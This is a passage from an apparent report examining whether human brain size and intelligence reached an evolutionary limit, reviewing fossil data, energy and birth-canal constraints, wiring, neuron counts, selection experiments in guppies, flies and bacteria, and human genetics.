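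Their test does not fully support their conclusion. Averaging by century gives 578 recent skulls the same weight as a single skull from another century, and so few skulls come from the critical period that the test could easily miss a real fall in brain size. DeSilva (2023) maintained that brains had shrunk and pointed out that anthropologists have reported a reduction since 1934. But the 1934 report described a decrease in Europe over the last 10,000 or 20,000 years, which supports the shrinkage but not the date claimed for it.

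The estimated fall in brain size, if any, depends heavily on which modern average is used. Tattersall's two figures imply a drop of 11 per cent. Villmoare and Grabowski cite published modern averages from about 1,340 to 1,460 cm³, and the highest of these would make the drop less than 3 per cent. Bodies have also become smaller, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank more than the change in body size would predict. A modest decrease since the ice age seems likely, but its date and cause are unsettled.

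Neanderthals and ice-age *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering, yet they bore and fed children whose brains grew at least as large as ours. Neither food nor childbirth can therefore have set a hard limit at today's average brain size. Tattersall proposes that language made symbolic thought possible, and that this way of thinking achieved better results with less brain tissue. This is speculative, but if he is right, people became cleverer while their brains shrank.

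### What a plateau can mean

A level stretch in the fossil record might mean that brains had reached a peak of fitness, that a resource such as food limited them, or that evolution had not had time to do more. For size alone, lack of time is the least plausible explanation. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, close to the rate that biologists observe in living populations. If one standard deviation is about 130 cm³, changes of that size, all in the same direction, would add 500 cm³ in 26 generations. The estimate is rough because the fossils are far apart, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the growth would take only about 65,000 years. Most of the changes between generations must therefore have cancelled each other out.

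Time may have limited changes in the brain's design much more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that if one mutation helps only alongside another, the other must become common before selection can favour the first. Long chains of such mutations take many generations, however strong selection is. He thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains after a few hundred thousand generations of separate evolution.

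A fitness peak and an energy budget are harder to tell apart, because either could keep brain size steady until conditions changed. The plateau from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago ended, so it was not a permanent limit. But better food could have ended it, and so could a rare mutation or a change of climate that altered which brains selection favored. The present plateau, if it began 300,000 years ago, is shorter than either of the two that Gingerich identified, so it gives little reason to think that our lineage's brains had finished growing.

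Primate brains generally grew over evolutionary time, both in absolute terms and relative to the body, but they shrank along several branches of the family tree. Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) found this pattern in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* by estimating ancestors' brain sizes from 37 living and 23 extinct primate species. The decreases fit better with each species having a best brain size that depends on its circumstances than with the idea that primates always benefit from more brain and only lack the means to grow it.

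### The energy budget

In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the best-known account of how our ancestors got the energy for larger brains. The human brain uses a lot of energy, yet a resting human uses about as much in total as expected for a mammal of the same weight, so some other part of the body must use less. Aiello and Wheeler suggested the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is small in humans. On their *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, richer food such as meat allowed our ancestors to manage with a smaller gut, and the energy saved supported a larger brain.

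Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011 and found no general tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts, although they did tend to carry less fat. Other researchers have found a trade-off between brain and muscle in primates, and guppies bred for larger brains developed smaller guts. The evidence suggests that animals have to make up for the energy a bigger brain uses, but that they don't all save it in the same organ.

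Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, looked for a trade-off between brain tissue and other tissues in living people. They scanned the brains, hearts, livers, kidneys and spleens of 70 young South Asian women in London and measured their muscle and fat. They left out the gut because it moves during a scan and blurs the image. Women with more brain tissue appeared to have less lean tissue elsewhere, with an estimated effect of −0.41, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, which includes zero. The estimate for fat was even less certain. A clearer result would still have been hard to interpret, because differences between living women may reflect how each grew up rather than how the species evolved.

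In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated how many hours a day a primate must eat to support its body and its neurons. Their figure of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons comes to 516 for the 86 billion in a human brain. Large apes spend up to about eight hours a day feeding, and a human on the same raw diet would need more than nine. An ape could therefore support a large body or a great many neurons, but not both. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which yields more energy from the same food.

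The timing is a problem for this conclusion, because brains were growing two million years ago and firm evidence that people used fire regularly is much more recent. Meat, marrow and pounded roots might have provided the extra energy without fire. The calculation makes it plausible that an ape's diet could not support a human brain, but it doesn't show which improvement in diet removed the limit.

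Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, doubts that energy sets the limit, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more blood. He cites calculations by Peter Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and metabolism alone would not constrain the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. These calculations cover what a body could supply to a brain, but not whether a forager could have found enough food, which is the limit Aiello and Wheeler had in mind.

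An objection that is harder to answer is that the food budget was never fixed. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) lists ways an animal can increase its food supply, including tools, cooperative hunting, food storage and moving to richer habitats. A cleverer animal should be better at most of them. If so, a bigger brain could bring in the extra food it needs, and anyone who thinks scarce food ended brain growth has to explain why extra intelligence stopped bringing in enough.

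### The birth canal

Anthropologists call the trade-off between upright walking and a wide birth canal the *obstetrical dilemma*. The usual account is that humans evolved to be born early as a compromise. A human newborn is helpless, and its brain is less than a third of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in a chimpanzee.

Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this in 2012. They found little evidence that wider hips make walking less efficient, and they pointed out that human pregnancy is long for a primate of our size. In their view, the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens. Late in pregnancy, a woman uses energy at roughly twice her resting rate, near the most a person can sustain for months, and the growing fetus would soon need more than she could provide. If they are right, the limit on brain size at birth is another energy limit, and the pelvis evolved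 to fit the baby.

The metabolic account does not easily explain why the baby's head fits so tightly through the mother's pelvis. Obstructed labour has killed many mothers and babies, so selection should have widened the pelvis if a wider one had no disadvantages. One possible disadvantage is that a wider opening gives less support to the organs above it. Both accounts may be partly true. A mother's energy use approaches a ceiling at about the time of birth, but this does not prove that nearing the ceiling triggers birth.

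The dispute matters less for the adult brain because most brain growth happens after birth. Hofman argues that the adult brain could expand further without a radical change in how the fetus develops. Further expansion would require a longer childhood, which Bostrom and Sandberg thought was dangerous for our ancestors. Yudkowsky accepts that difficult births would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. But many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived, so he doubts that human heads are already as large as birth allows. The birth canal probably added to the evolutionary disadvantages of large brains without determining their size.

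### Wiring and delay

Hofman favors a limit that comes from geometry and would affect any large brain organized like a primate's, whereas scarce food and narrow hips limit brains only in certain animals.

If every part of a brain had its own connection to every other part, *n* parts would need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections. Ten parts would need 90 and twenty would need 380, so doubling the parts would more than quadruple the connections. A bigger brain would also need longer connections, and signals would take longer to arrive. A nerve fibre conducts faster if it is thicker or has a sheath of fatty insulation, but either change takes up space.

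Real brains avoid most of this by connecting each part to only a small fraction of the others. Hofman estimates that each small processing unit in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to reach any unit in about two steps. Folding the cortex also shortens the connections. Even so, *white matter*, the tissue made of long-range fibres, rises from 9 per cent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset to about 35 per cent in humans. Hofman's equations predict that it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³.

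Hofman then extends the trends to find where growth would stop helping. The cortex and its fibres grow faster than the brain as a whole, so the room left for everything else first increases and then decreases. In his model, this room is greatest at a brain size of about 3,500 cm³ and disappears at about 8,750 cm³, where the brain would be all cortex. Hofman takes 3,500 cm³ as the size of greatest processing capacity. Using a separate model of the trade-off between the number of connections and the speed of signals, Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the best size is about twice the present one and that the human brain performs 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible level.

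Hofman concludes that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", but his figures are at least as consistent with something else having stopped brain growth. He puts the limit at two or three times our brain size, so it cannot be what stopped growth at 1,400 cm³. His model also measures the space left for other structures, which is only loosely related to how well a brain thinks. Elephants and sperm whales have brains larger than 3,500 cm³, so an animal can live with a brain that size, although they are not primates and their brains may be wired differently. Hofman allows that new structures or more specialised areas could change the result.

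Wiring is the limit in this section most likely to have a counterpart in machines. Any device with many parts in three dimensions has to give up space and time to the connections between them. Silicon greatly changes how much space and time the connections take, but they still take some.

### Counting neurons

Brain volume can be a poor guide to the number of neurons because neurons differ in size. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues instead dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in a sample. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, roughly as expected for a primate with a brain of our size. In rodents, by contrast, species with larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing more than 30 kilograms.

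The human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up, which makes it less likely to be the perfected form of a special design. Our ancestors inherited an efficient way to add neurons and added more than other primates did.

The number of neurons doesn't determine intelligence by itself. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, fewer than a person's. But the number of cortical neurons doesn't seem to predict ability by itself either. A 2014 study of the long-finned pilot whale estimated 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. This comparison is uncertain because counting methods differ and nobody has a good test of a pilot whale's intelligence.

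### Birds and the second design

Crows and parrots use tools, solve unfamiliar problems and remember past events, with brains that often weigh less than 10 grams. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues explained part of this in 2016 by counting the neurons of 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same weight. A blue-and-yellow macaw, whose brain is about the size of a walnut, has about 1.9 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion there, in a brain four times as heavy. Bird neurons also seem to use less energy.

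Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long disagreed about whether they inherited their forebrain circuits from it. Two teams published evidence in *Science* in 2025. Fernando García-Moreno's group compared how the circuits for sight and hearing develop in chickens, mice and geckos. The circuits end up with a similar layout, but their neurons arise in different places and at different times, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group compared the active genes in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in birds and mammals, but many of the excitatory ones had diverged. Birds and mammals apparently evolved different circuits from partly shared types of neurons.

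At least two brain designs, those of mammals and birds, can support something like ape-level problem-solving, as one would expect if the fitness landscape has several peaks. This counts against the idea that the layered mammalian cortex is the only good way to build a clever brain, and gives us reason to doubt that it is the best. Primates cannot evolve a bird's brain by small steps, even if bird brains pack in more neurons for their weight.

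No one knows how much better a large brain built like a bird's would be. If the macaw's advantage in neuron density held at human size, such a brain would have well over 150 billion neurons. But flight keeps birds light, so no bird has had a brain near that size, and the density might fall as the wiring grew. Both designs also use the same slow, watery cells, so they show that evolution found more than one way to build a brain from neurons, but they provide no direct evidence about machines made of something else.

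### Is high intelligence worth its cost to an animal?

Flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, but intelligence that can build a technological society evolved only once. Arold asks why, and finds that none of the usual proposed obstacles is enough to explain it. Many animals use tools, live in complex societies or care for their young for a long time, and elephants, whales and some birds have evolved abilities that resemble those of apes. He therefore proposes that technological intelligence is usually bad for the animal that has it. The disadvantages he has in mind include the energy a powerful mind uses and the emotional and social complications it brings.

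Arold argues by elimination and concedes that nobody can calculate how often all the necessary traits should occur together in one species. If they rarely do, human intelligence might be unique without being harmful. *Homo floresiensis* interests Arold because it made tools as advanced as those of species with brains three times as large. A small brain may have been enough for much of what hominins needed to do.

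Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive at all. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. The comparison is not quite fair, since horseshoe crabs are a group of species and humans are a single species. Natural selection also doesn't favour traits for helping a lineage last millions of years. Klotz himself cites a study in which birds with larger brains for their size had lower death rates.

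Hominin brains tripled in size in two million years despite considerable drawbacks, so larger brains evidently gave our ancestors a net advantage for much of that time. Arold's account of why larger brains usually don't must therefore also explain why that advantage ended. If this account were right about our ancestors, it would help the popular claim, because evolution might then have stopped at a level where more intelligence was still possible but brought no net advantage.

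### Did the returns to bigger brains fall?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the same growth to argue that intelligence does not become steeply harder to increase. He was asking whether a self-improving AI could keep improving or would soon run into diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky first argues that in a species near equilibrium, a little extra energy should raise fitness by about the same amount wherever the body uses it, because otherwise selection would shift how the energy is used. If a mutation let the brain do its present work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20, and more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more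 on light.

Yudkowsky adds that brain size increased only about fourfold from australopiths to humans. If each equal gain in intelligence required many times more computing power than the last, as some people argue, the increase should have been far larger. The later stages also did not take much longer than the earlier ones. He thinks the record looks linear or slightly faster than linear.

The growth of hominin brains doesn't establish that the returns to extra brain held up, because brains can also grow when they become easier to feed, and hominin diets did improve. Suppose four successive additions of 100 cm³ add 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 surviving offspring, with returns halving each time. If feeding each 100 cm³ reduces surviving offspring by 0.05, growth stops after 200 cm³. If better food cuts that loss to 0.015, growth continues to 400 cm³, even though returns fall just as steeply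 as before.

Brain volume also shows how much brains grew, but not how much cognitive ability that growth added. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works rather than in its size, and that the record shows "very little quantitatively" about how much ability larger brains added. He also acknowledges that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and that the gains from size may have levelled off recently.

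He also argues that if returns had been falling, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. But several hominins had brains close to ours in size, and one of them, the Neanderthals, survived until about 40,000 years ago. Humans are far ahead of their nearest living relatives partly because the relatives in between died out.

The most serious rival explanation is that brains expanded because our ancestors lived among and learned from other people. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that culture drove the expansion. A large memory is more useful in a group that has a lot to teach, and a group whose members have large memories accumulates more to teach, so brains and knowledge could have grown together. The older social brain hypothesis is that group life itself drove the expansion, because keeping track of allies and rivals becomes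 harder as groups grow. On either account, the benefit of a larger brain depended on the group its owner lived in, so we can't assume that extra capacity would benefit a machine working on an engineering problem as much.

These explanations also have problems. *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that diet predicts brain size among primates better than social life does. Tattersall thinks that social processes within a species should have made brains grow smoothly, whereas most increases in brain size came with new species. His objection is weaker than it looks, because few skulls have been found and a gradual change between two of them would look sudden. Yudkowsky accepts that language and larger populations explain some of humanity's achievements. If they explain most of them, individual brains improved less than the gap between what chimpanzees have done and a Moon landing suggests.

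The fossil record isn't enough to establish which of these accounts is right, because diet, tools, group size and culture all changed along with the brain, and their effects can't be tested separately. The populations whose brains grew in Asia, Europe and Africa shared ancestors, and with them much of their anatomy and way of life, so they aren't three independent trials. Only one lineage went on to build a technological society. Yudkowsky points out that even this single success is a biased sample, because on a planet where such intelligence never evolved, nobody would be there to notice.

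## What selection experiments and human genetics show

Fossils show how much brains grew, but diet, tools and culture changed at the same time. In a breeding experiment, a biologist can select parents for brain size or learning ability over several generations, keep food and surroundings the same, and measure what the descendants gain and lose.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues started with three populations of 75 breeding pairs, descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They then compared the weight of the parents' brains with the weight expected for their body length. In each population, the young of the top fifth of pairs founded a large-brained line and the young of the bottom fifth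 founded a small-brained line. After two generations, the two types of line differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size but had the same body size.

The researchers then trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols. When they put up the cards without food, large-brained females swam to the correct card more often. But the large-brained lines had guts about 20 per cent smaller in males and 8 per cent smaller in females, and produced about 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood.

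Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning. They suggested that large-brained fish might have been hungrier or paid more attention to visual signs. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten during every training session, and that large-brained and small-brained females were about equally willing to feed. The comparison of willingness to feed used a sample of only 24, which could easily miss a modest difference. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) provides better support, reporting that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such advantage among 96 females that had to keep relearning which choice brought a reward. By the fifth generation, the lines differed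 by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. A larger brain therefore seems to help with some kinds of learning and not others.

Larger brains helped female guppies, but not males, survive a predator. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and later added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts them. About 50 per cent of large-brained females survived, compared with 44 per cent of small-brained females. Among males, 38 per cent of the large-brained and 40 per cent of the small-brained survived, a gap too small to show a real difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier for the predator to see.

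In tanks without predators, the large-brained guppies lived for an average of 1,044 days, compared with 1,274 for the small-brained ones (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019, *Large brains, short life*). Each fish lived alone and had nearly as much food as it would eat. The large-brained lines also had a weaker innate immune response, and their young grew more slowly. Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that a bigger brain leaves fewer resources for maintaining the body, but they did not establish why the fish died.

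These fish died early even though they had plenty of food. In the invented example at the start of this report, a bigger food supply immediately made a bigger brain worth having. But real animals may need many generations to take advantage of extra food, because they inherit a way of dividing resources among their organs.

### Flies and wasps bred for learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected for learning itself. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then removed the quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter were more likely to leave descendants. Learning improved markedly within about 15 generations.

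In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki made fly larvae compete for food with a standard strain. Larvae from the lines bred for learning competed less well than larvae from unselected populations. The larvae had no use for the adults' skill at choosing where to lay eggs, so the ability came with a disadvantage even when it brought no benefit. The difference remained after Mery and Kawecki crossed the replicate populations, which suggests that inbreeding did not cause it.

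The trade-off also appears when flies are selected for traits other than learning. Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, found that flies adapted to poor food had become worse at learning. In the same year, Joep Burger and colleagues reported that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than unselected flies, while flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

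Fast learning seems to harm parasitic wasps much less. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long as unselected wasps and had as many offspring. The only sign of harm was that their learning ability gradually fell back when the breeders stopped selecting for it. According to *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, male worms bred for learning smells survived less well but fathered more offspring, so their overall fitness may have risen.

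### Why the experiments point to a trade-off

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three possible reasons why animals' learning ability stays moderate. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack usable genetic variation, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits. A trap, where no small step upward is available to evolution, falls under the second reason.

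The guppy and fly experiments are strong evidence against a trap for brain size and learning in those species. If no small genetic change could have increased brain size, selective breeding would not have produced larger brains. But brain size increased within two generations in all three guppy populations. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the speed to gene variants that the founding fish already carried. Natural selection could therefore have made guppies' brains larger but had not, plausibly because of the drawbacks of larger brains.

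Suppose a slightly larger brain raises a guppy's chance of surviving to breed by 5 per cent but reduces its number of young by 8 per cent. Its fitness is then 1.05 × 0.92, or about 0.97 times that of a smaller-brained guppy, and selection keeps brains small. If more predators arrive and the survival advantage rises to 12 per cent, relative fitness becomes 1.12 × 0.92, or about 1.03, and brains can start growing at once. The smaller brain was therefore a constrained fitness optimum before the predators came. A population in a trap would instead stay where it was until a rare combination of mutations arose.

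The guppy project bred lines for larger and smaller brains, with no unselected line for comparison, so it shows that the two extremes differ but not that fitness is highest at the natural size. Breeders also select whichever variants change the trait fastest. Over thousands of generations, natural selection might find variants with smaller drawbacks, in which case the experiments overstate the drawbacks that would arise in nature.

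A second set of guppies, bred for the size of one brain region, shows some sign of this. Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, selected for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which handles much of learning and memory. The telencephalon changed substantially in four generations, while other regions did not. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, tested 121 groups of eight fish from these lines with a model predator. Large-telencephalon groups reached the safe side in 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 for the others, and were about as accurate. Nobody has yet reported smaller guts or broods in these lines. Enlarging one useful region may take fewer resources than enlarging the whole brain.

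Changes in brain size are less consistent in wild fish. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* reports that after biologists moved guppies from streams with many predators to streams with few, relative brain size increased by between almost nothing and 12.5 per cent, depending on the stream. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that predators favour bigger brains, and it suggests that selection on brain size was weak or depended on conditions that nobody measured. Leslie Aiello, who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the breeding result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals.

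All these animals changed modestly within an existing design, so the experiments cannot show whether guppies or people could have a very different and better brain that evolution could reach only through less fit intermediate forms. The experiments are, however, some evidence against the idea that a species' brain stays the same size because it cannot get larger.

### Bacteria that have not stopped improving

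Most breeding experiments on animals last no more than a few dozen generations, which is too short to show whether a population reaches a peak. In 1988 Richard Lenski began an experiment long enough to test this. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and gave them the same sugar solution every day. Each day the researchers move one hundredth of each population into a fresh flask, where it goes through between six and seven generations. They also freeze samples so that they can later revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

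In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed the first 50,000 generations. Fitness, measured as growth rate relative to the ancestor, had risen by about 70 per cent. Most of the gain came in the first 10,000 generations, but fitness was still rising at the end. The researchers compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly. The power law fitted better and, when fitted to the first 20,000 generations alone, predicted later fitness well.

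A power law has no maximum, but it can become nearly flat. Extended to 2.5 billion generations, the curve gives a fitness of only about 4.7 times the ancestor's. Nobody can check an extrapolation that long, and a population may reach a peak after the observations end.

One of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to take in citrate, which is in the solution but which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria with this ability took over their flask, and the population grew several times denser. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples from many dates to see whether the ability would evolve again. It did, but rarely, and only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They also tested more than eight trillion ancestral cells, and none evolved it. They concluded that earlier mutations had made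 the final one possible or useful.

Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the long wait for *E. coli* to evolve the ability to grow on citrate was due more to the experiment's conditions than to the bacteria. When they kept *E. coli* for longer on citrate with little else to eat, it evolved the ability repeatedly, in some cases within about a dozen generations. Both results can be right, because an ability that rarely evolves under some conditions may evolve quickly under others. The fact that a species has not evolved an ability is therefore poor evidence that it can't.

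Lenski's bacteria descended from a single ancestor poorly adapted to the flask and evolved in an unchanging environment, in populations of hundreds of millions. Yet they have not clearly reached a fitness peak in tens of thousands of generations. Hominin brains tripled in size over two million years, or about 80,000 human generations, in much smaller populations whose surroundings kept changing. This comparison weakens any assumption that our ancestors must have had time to reach a peak. But the bacterial result concerns overall fitness. Bacteria can keep getting fitter through hundreds of small adjustments while a trait such as cell size changes little, and human brains might likewise have stayed the same while immunity or digestion improved.

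### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

Andrei Papkou and colleagues (2023) measured a fitness landscape almost completely. They chose nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They used gene editing to make nearly all of the 4⁹, or 262,144, possible combinations of those letters, then let the bacteria compete with the drug present, so that the most resistant variants became the most common.

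The researchers found 514 peaks, compared with about 9,400 expected on a fully random landscape of that size. Most of the peaks were low, but when the researchers simulated evolution on the measured landscape from random working variants, about three quarters of the populations climbed to one of the high peaks. There were many uphill routes to the high peaks, and many starting points led to several of them, so the peak a population reached depended on chance.

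This is direct evidence that a landscape with many peaks need not trap evolution at a poor one, but it covers only nine letters in one bacterial gene under one drug. Thousands of genes affect a brain, and as the theory in an earlier section showed, adding more groups of interacting positions can make a landscape harder to cross even when each group is easy. Natural selection also acts on the brain through food, predators, disease and other people at the same time. The bacterial result therefore leaves the shape of the human landscape unknown.

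### Many variants of small effect

Nobody breeds people for intelligence, so geneticists study the variation that already exists. In a *genome-wide association study*, they compare the DNA of many people at millions of positions and look for variants that are slightly more common in those with higher scores on intelligence tests. They can then add up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, to get a *polygenic score*.

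Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) studied test scores from about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to intelligence. Their polygenic score accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the differences in test results among people outside the study. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied years of schooling, which are easier to collect than test scores, in three million people. They found 3,952 variants linked to schooling, and each copy of a typical variant was associated with about 1.4 extra weeks of it. Their polygenic score accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in schooling.

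Some of these links are not effects of a person's own genes. Groups with different ancestry may live in different conditions, and parents with more education pass on circumstances as well as variants. In 2018, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants Icelandic parents carried but did not pass on still predicted their children's schooling, with about 30 per cent of the effect of the variants they did pass on. The variants not passed on must have affected schooling through the home or the wider family.

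Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random. When Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) compared about 178,000 siblings, the estimated effects on schooling fell by nearly half, and those on cognitive test scores fell by less. Much of what these studies detect is therefore a real effect of inherited variants, but it is considerably smaller than the headline figures.

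Brain size explains little of the variation in intelligence test scores. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans and test scores for more than 13,000 people in Britain and found a correlation of 0.19, which means that brain volume accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in scores. If a standard deviation of brain volume is about 130 cm³, an extra 130 cm³ goes with about three IQ points. James Lee and colleagues found a similar correlation when they compared siblings, which suggests that family background doesn't explain the link, so a larger brain probably does help a little.

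These results rule out one version of the popular claim, that human intelligence is at a local optimum *of intelligence*, where every small genetic change would lower it. For each of these variants, one version is associated with slightly higher scores, and everyone carries thousands of the less favourable versions. Small changes that would make a given person slightly cleverer therefore almost certainly exist, though they would not necessarily raise fitness.

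### Hsu's argument from unused combinations

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu went much further with the same kind of data, arguing that a person who carried every favourable variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000. No such person has lived, because no one inherits anything close to all of these variants.

Suppose that 10,000 positions in the genome affect test scores equally, and that each has a favourable and an unfavourable version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each position, so an average person carries 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation, calculated as for coin tosses, is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71 copies. A person with all 20,000 would be 10,000 copies above average, which is 141 of these genetic standard deviations. If genes account for half the variance in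 scores, as many twin studies suggest, that equals 100 standard deviations of the scores.

Actual people occupy a narrow band in the middle of the possible range. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest score among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be between six and seven standard deviations above average.

Selective breeding of crops and farm animals gives Hsu's reasoning some support. Breeders in Illinois have selected maize for high oil content since 1896, raising the oil content from about 5 per cent to more than 20. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reared a chicken strain from 1957 and one from 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds averaged 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds averaged 4.2. Breeders reached sizes far outside the original range largely by accumulating many small genetic differences.

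But the figure of 100 standard deviations depends on the effects continuing to add up. An association study measures the average effect of each variant in people who carry ordinary mixtures of the others. Even if the variants interact strongly, adding their average effects can predict scores well near the middle of the range, where combinations resemble those in the sample. No study has observed how the variants act together in a person with all 20,000 favourable copies. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* cites crosses between fruit fly lines bred for learning that suggested strong epistasis, or interaction between genes, so improvements from different lines may not add up.

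Side effects could stop the increase much earlier. Modern broiler chickens often have leg and heart problems, and they survive because farmers look after them. The guppies with 9 per cent larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young. A body that could support seven standard deviations of extra ability might fail at fifteen, even if the variants kept improving the brain.

Current genetic scores are also a weak guide to which variants to choose. They mostly use markers near the variants responsible, and they capture a small part of the inherited differences. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better data would increase that figure, but not to anywhere near a thousand points.

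An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ measures a person's position relative to other people, and no one is near that level. Hsu himself acknowledged that scores in that range may mean nothing.

Taken literally, then, Hsu's figure is an extrapolation at least fifteen times beyond anything anyone has seen. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that human biology probably allows somewhat more intelligence than any person has had, though nobody knows how much more. Even a tenth of his headroom, ten standard deviations, would exceed every human who has lived, and plant and animal breeding suggests that additive gains can go some way outside the natural range.

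### Why selection left useful variants unused

If thousands of variants raise intelligence, Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge applies to each of them: why has selection not spread it to everyone?

The unused variants may have effects too small for selection to overcome drift. In the calculation above, one favourable copy adds about 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.15 IQ points. In humans, drift outweighs selection when a variant changes fitness by less than about one part in 20,000. A favourable copy would fall below that level if one full standard deviation of intelligence raised fitness by less than 0.5 per cent. Drift could therefore explain the unused variants if intelligence had almost no effect on fitness.

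If the effect was larger, say 5 per cent per standard deviation, each copy would raise fitness by one part in 2,000. Selection could act on that, but by Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, such a variant would need around 18,000 generations, or about 450,000 years, to go from very rare to common. New mutations would keep arising, and most of those that affect the brain are harmful. A population could carry thousands of slightly harmful variants indefinitely, because selection would remove them only about as fast as new ones appeared.

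The remaining possibility is that the variants have drawbacks elsewhere, and psychiatric conditions are the most discussed. Sikela and Searles Quick (2018), in *Genomic trade-offs*, propose that the genes that enlarged the human brain also contribute to autism and schizophrenia. They focus on a short stretch of protein-coding DNA called Olduvai. Humans have about 300 copies of it, great apes 90 to 130, monkeys 30 to 60, and other mammals fewer than ten. Most of the human copies lie in a part of chromosome 1 where extra DNA is more often associated with autism and large heads, and missing DNA with schizophrenia and small heads. The region gains and loses copies easily, so the instability that helped brains grow might also keep producing disorders.

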